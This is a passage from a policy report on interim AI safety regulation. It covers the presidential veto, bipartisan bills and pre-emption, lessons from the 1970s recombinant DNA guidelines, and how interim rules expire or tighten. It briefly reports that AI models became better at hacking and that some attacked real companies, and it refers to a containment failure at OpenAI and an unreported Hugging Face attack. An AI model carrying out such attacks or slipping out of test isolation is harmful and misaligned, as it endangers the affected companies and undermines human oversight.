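The main obstacle is the president's veto. Overriding it takes two thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. A bill that gives an agency the power to block releases would need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto threat as a chance for light regulation. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome that result, but his description of the bargaining seems right.

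A binding law could win some Republican votes. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September, Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was working on an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. One of their main reasons was the resignation of an Anthropic safety researcher. The accord's signatories have also accepted that its steps might one day belong in law, so it would be awkward for them to oppose a bill that contains only those steps.

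The most likely federal law is probably a version of the three state laws, with audits, in return for some pre-emption of state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would override state laws for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

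Even a quick agreement would take time to have an effect. Illinois allowed about 18 months between signing its law and starting audits. If Congress passed a similar bill in July 2027 and allowed the same amount of time, federal audits would begin in January 2029.

### The recombinant DNA rules

Genetic engineering research went from a voluntary pause to detailed official rules in less than two years. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

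In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and adding DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Nobody had the power to enforce the request. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines.

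About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

The pause itself helped keep the interim period short. Scientists who wanted to do the experiments had to help finish the rules first, so delay held back the people best able to prevent it. Under most interim AI rules, a company can keep releasing models while it waits for standards. It may want the standards, but it loses nothing if they are late.

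The biologists could not measure how dangerous the new bacteria were, so they set standards for containing them. Laboratories already had ways of handling dangerous germs, and the NIH turned these into four levels of physical protection. For some experiments, it also required weakened bacteria with no more than a one in 100 million chance of preserving the new DNA outside the laboratory. Researchers could test whether bacteria met that limit without knowing how the DNA would affect people.

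AI companies could copy part of this. A standard for isolating a test network doesn't depend on knowing exactly how dangerous the model inside it is, and it would have directly addressed the failure at OpenAI. It would do much less for a publicly released model, since a developer can't contain a model while selling it to millions of people.

The third advantage was that most of the scientists depended on NIH grants, so the agency could make its guidelines binding without asking Congress for a law. An institution that ignored them could lose its funding. Commercial pressure was also weak, because the industry barely existed. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, started only in April 1976. The American government is a valuable customer for AI companies, but most of their money comes from elsewhere.

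The grant conditions did not bind private companies that took no NIH money. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the rules to them, but passed none. The NIH later invited companies to comply voluntarily. Some local governments acted on their own. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city, including commercial ones.

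The best-known success of scientific self-regulation produced binding rules quickly, but it may also have helped to forestall a general law. Many scientists opposed the bills that would have created one, and they could point to guidelines that seemed to be working. The public appears to have lost little without the law, since years of experiments passed without the feared epidemics and the NIH relaxed its rules.

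Evidence of risk from AI has so far grown, unlike in biology. Between the first company frameworks and the end of 2026, models became better at hacking and some attacked real companies. A gap in the rules that turned out to be harmless in biology could do much more damage with AI.

### How to end an interim rule

How an interim rule is set to end determines who benefits from a deadlock. Legislatures and standards committees often fail to act, so what happens to the rule if they do nothing matters more than their target date.

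| Way to end or change the rule | If nobody acts | Current examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule lapses | Pre-emption in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, after three years |
| Replacement by a named standard | The interim rule stays | The EU's code of practice; SB 53's incident reports, if California accepts a federal equivalent |
| Review duty | The rule stays unchanged | SB 53's yearly review of definitions |
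| Scheduled increase | The rule becomes stricter | Illinois audits from 2028 |
| None | The rule stays, or companies drop it | The 2026 accord |

An expiry date pushes legislators to return to the subject, but it is risky for a safety rule because companies that dislike the rule only have to prevent a new one from passing. An expiry date works much better for federal pre-emption of state laws. If Congress overrode state laws in mid-2027 for three years and then did nothing, the states would regain their powers in mid-2030. Companies that wanted a single national rule would have a reason to help Congress write a good one before then, which they would not have if pre-emption were permanent.

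An interim rule that stays in force until a named standard is ready to replace it leaves no gap. The EU's code works this way, but nobody has requested the harmonised standard that would replace it. The 2023 White House commitments were also meant to last until regulation replaced them, but they didn't specify who would judge whether a new regulation was close enough to replace them.

SB 53 protects the public against a weak federal replacement for its incident-reporting rules. California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal rule instead only if that rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own, and it has to withdraw its approval if the federal rule no longer qualifies. Congress could still pre-empt the state law altogether. SB 53 has no similar clause for safety frameworks and no expiry date.

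The act's annual review covers only some of its definitions. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It could suggest a spending threshold that would cover Northgate. But it doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which let the Hugging Face attack go unreported. No official has to tell legislators that this definition failed, although they can amend it at any time.

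The most promising method is to schedule stricter requirements in the law itself, because they take effect even if legislators later deadlock. Illinois's audits, for example, are set to begin in 2028 without further legislation. A legislature could do the same for tests by letting each developer use its own biology test until 2029 and requiring an officially approved one after that. Companies would have two years to help develop a test they could accept.

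If nobody produces the test in time, the legislature may postpone the duty, as the EU did for high-risk systems. The law should therefore include a fallback. If there is no approved test by 2029, a government-assigned evaluator could decide whether each developer's own test is good enough. A developer whose test is rejected would have to improve it before releasing the model.
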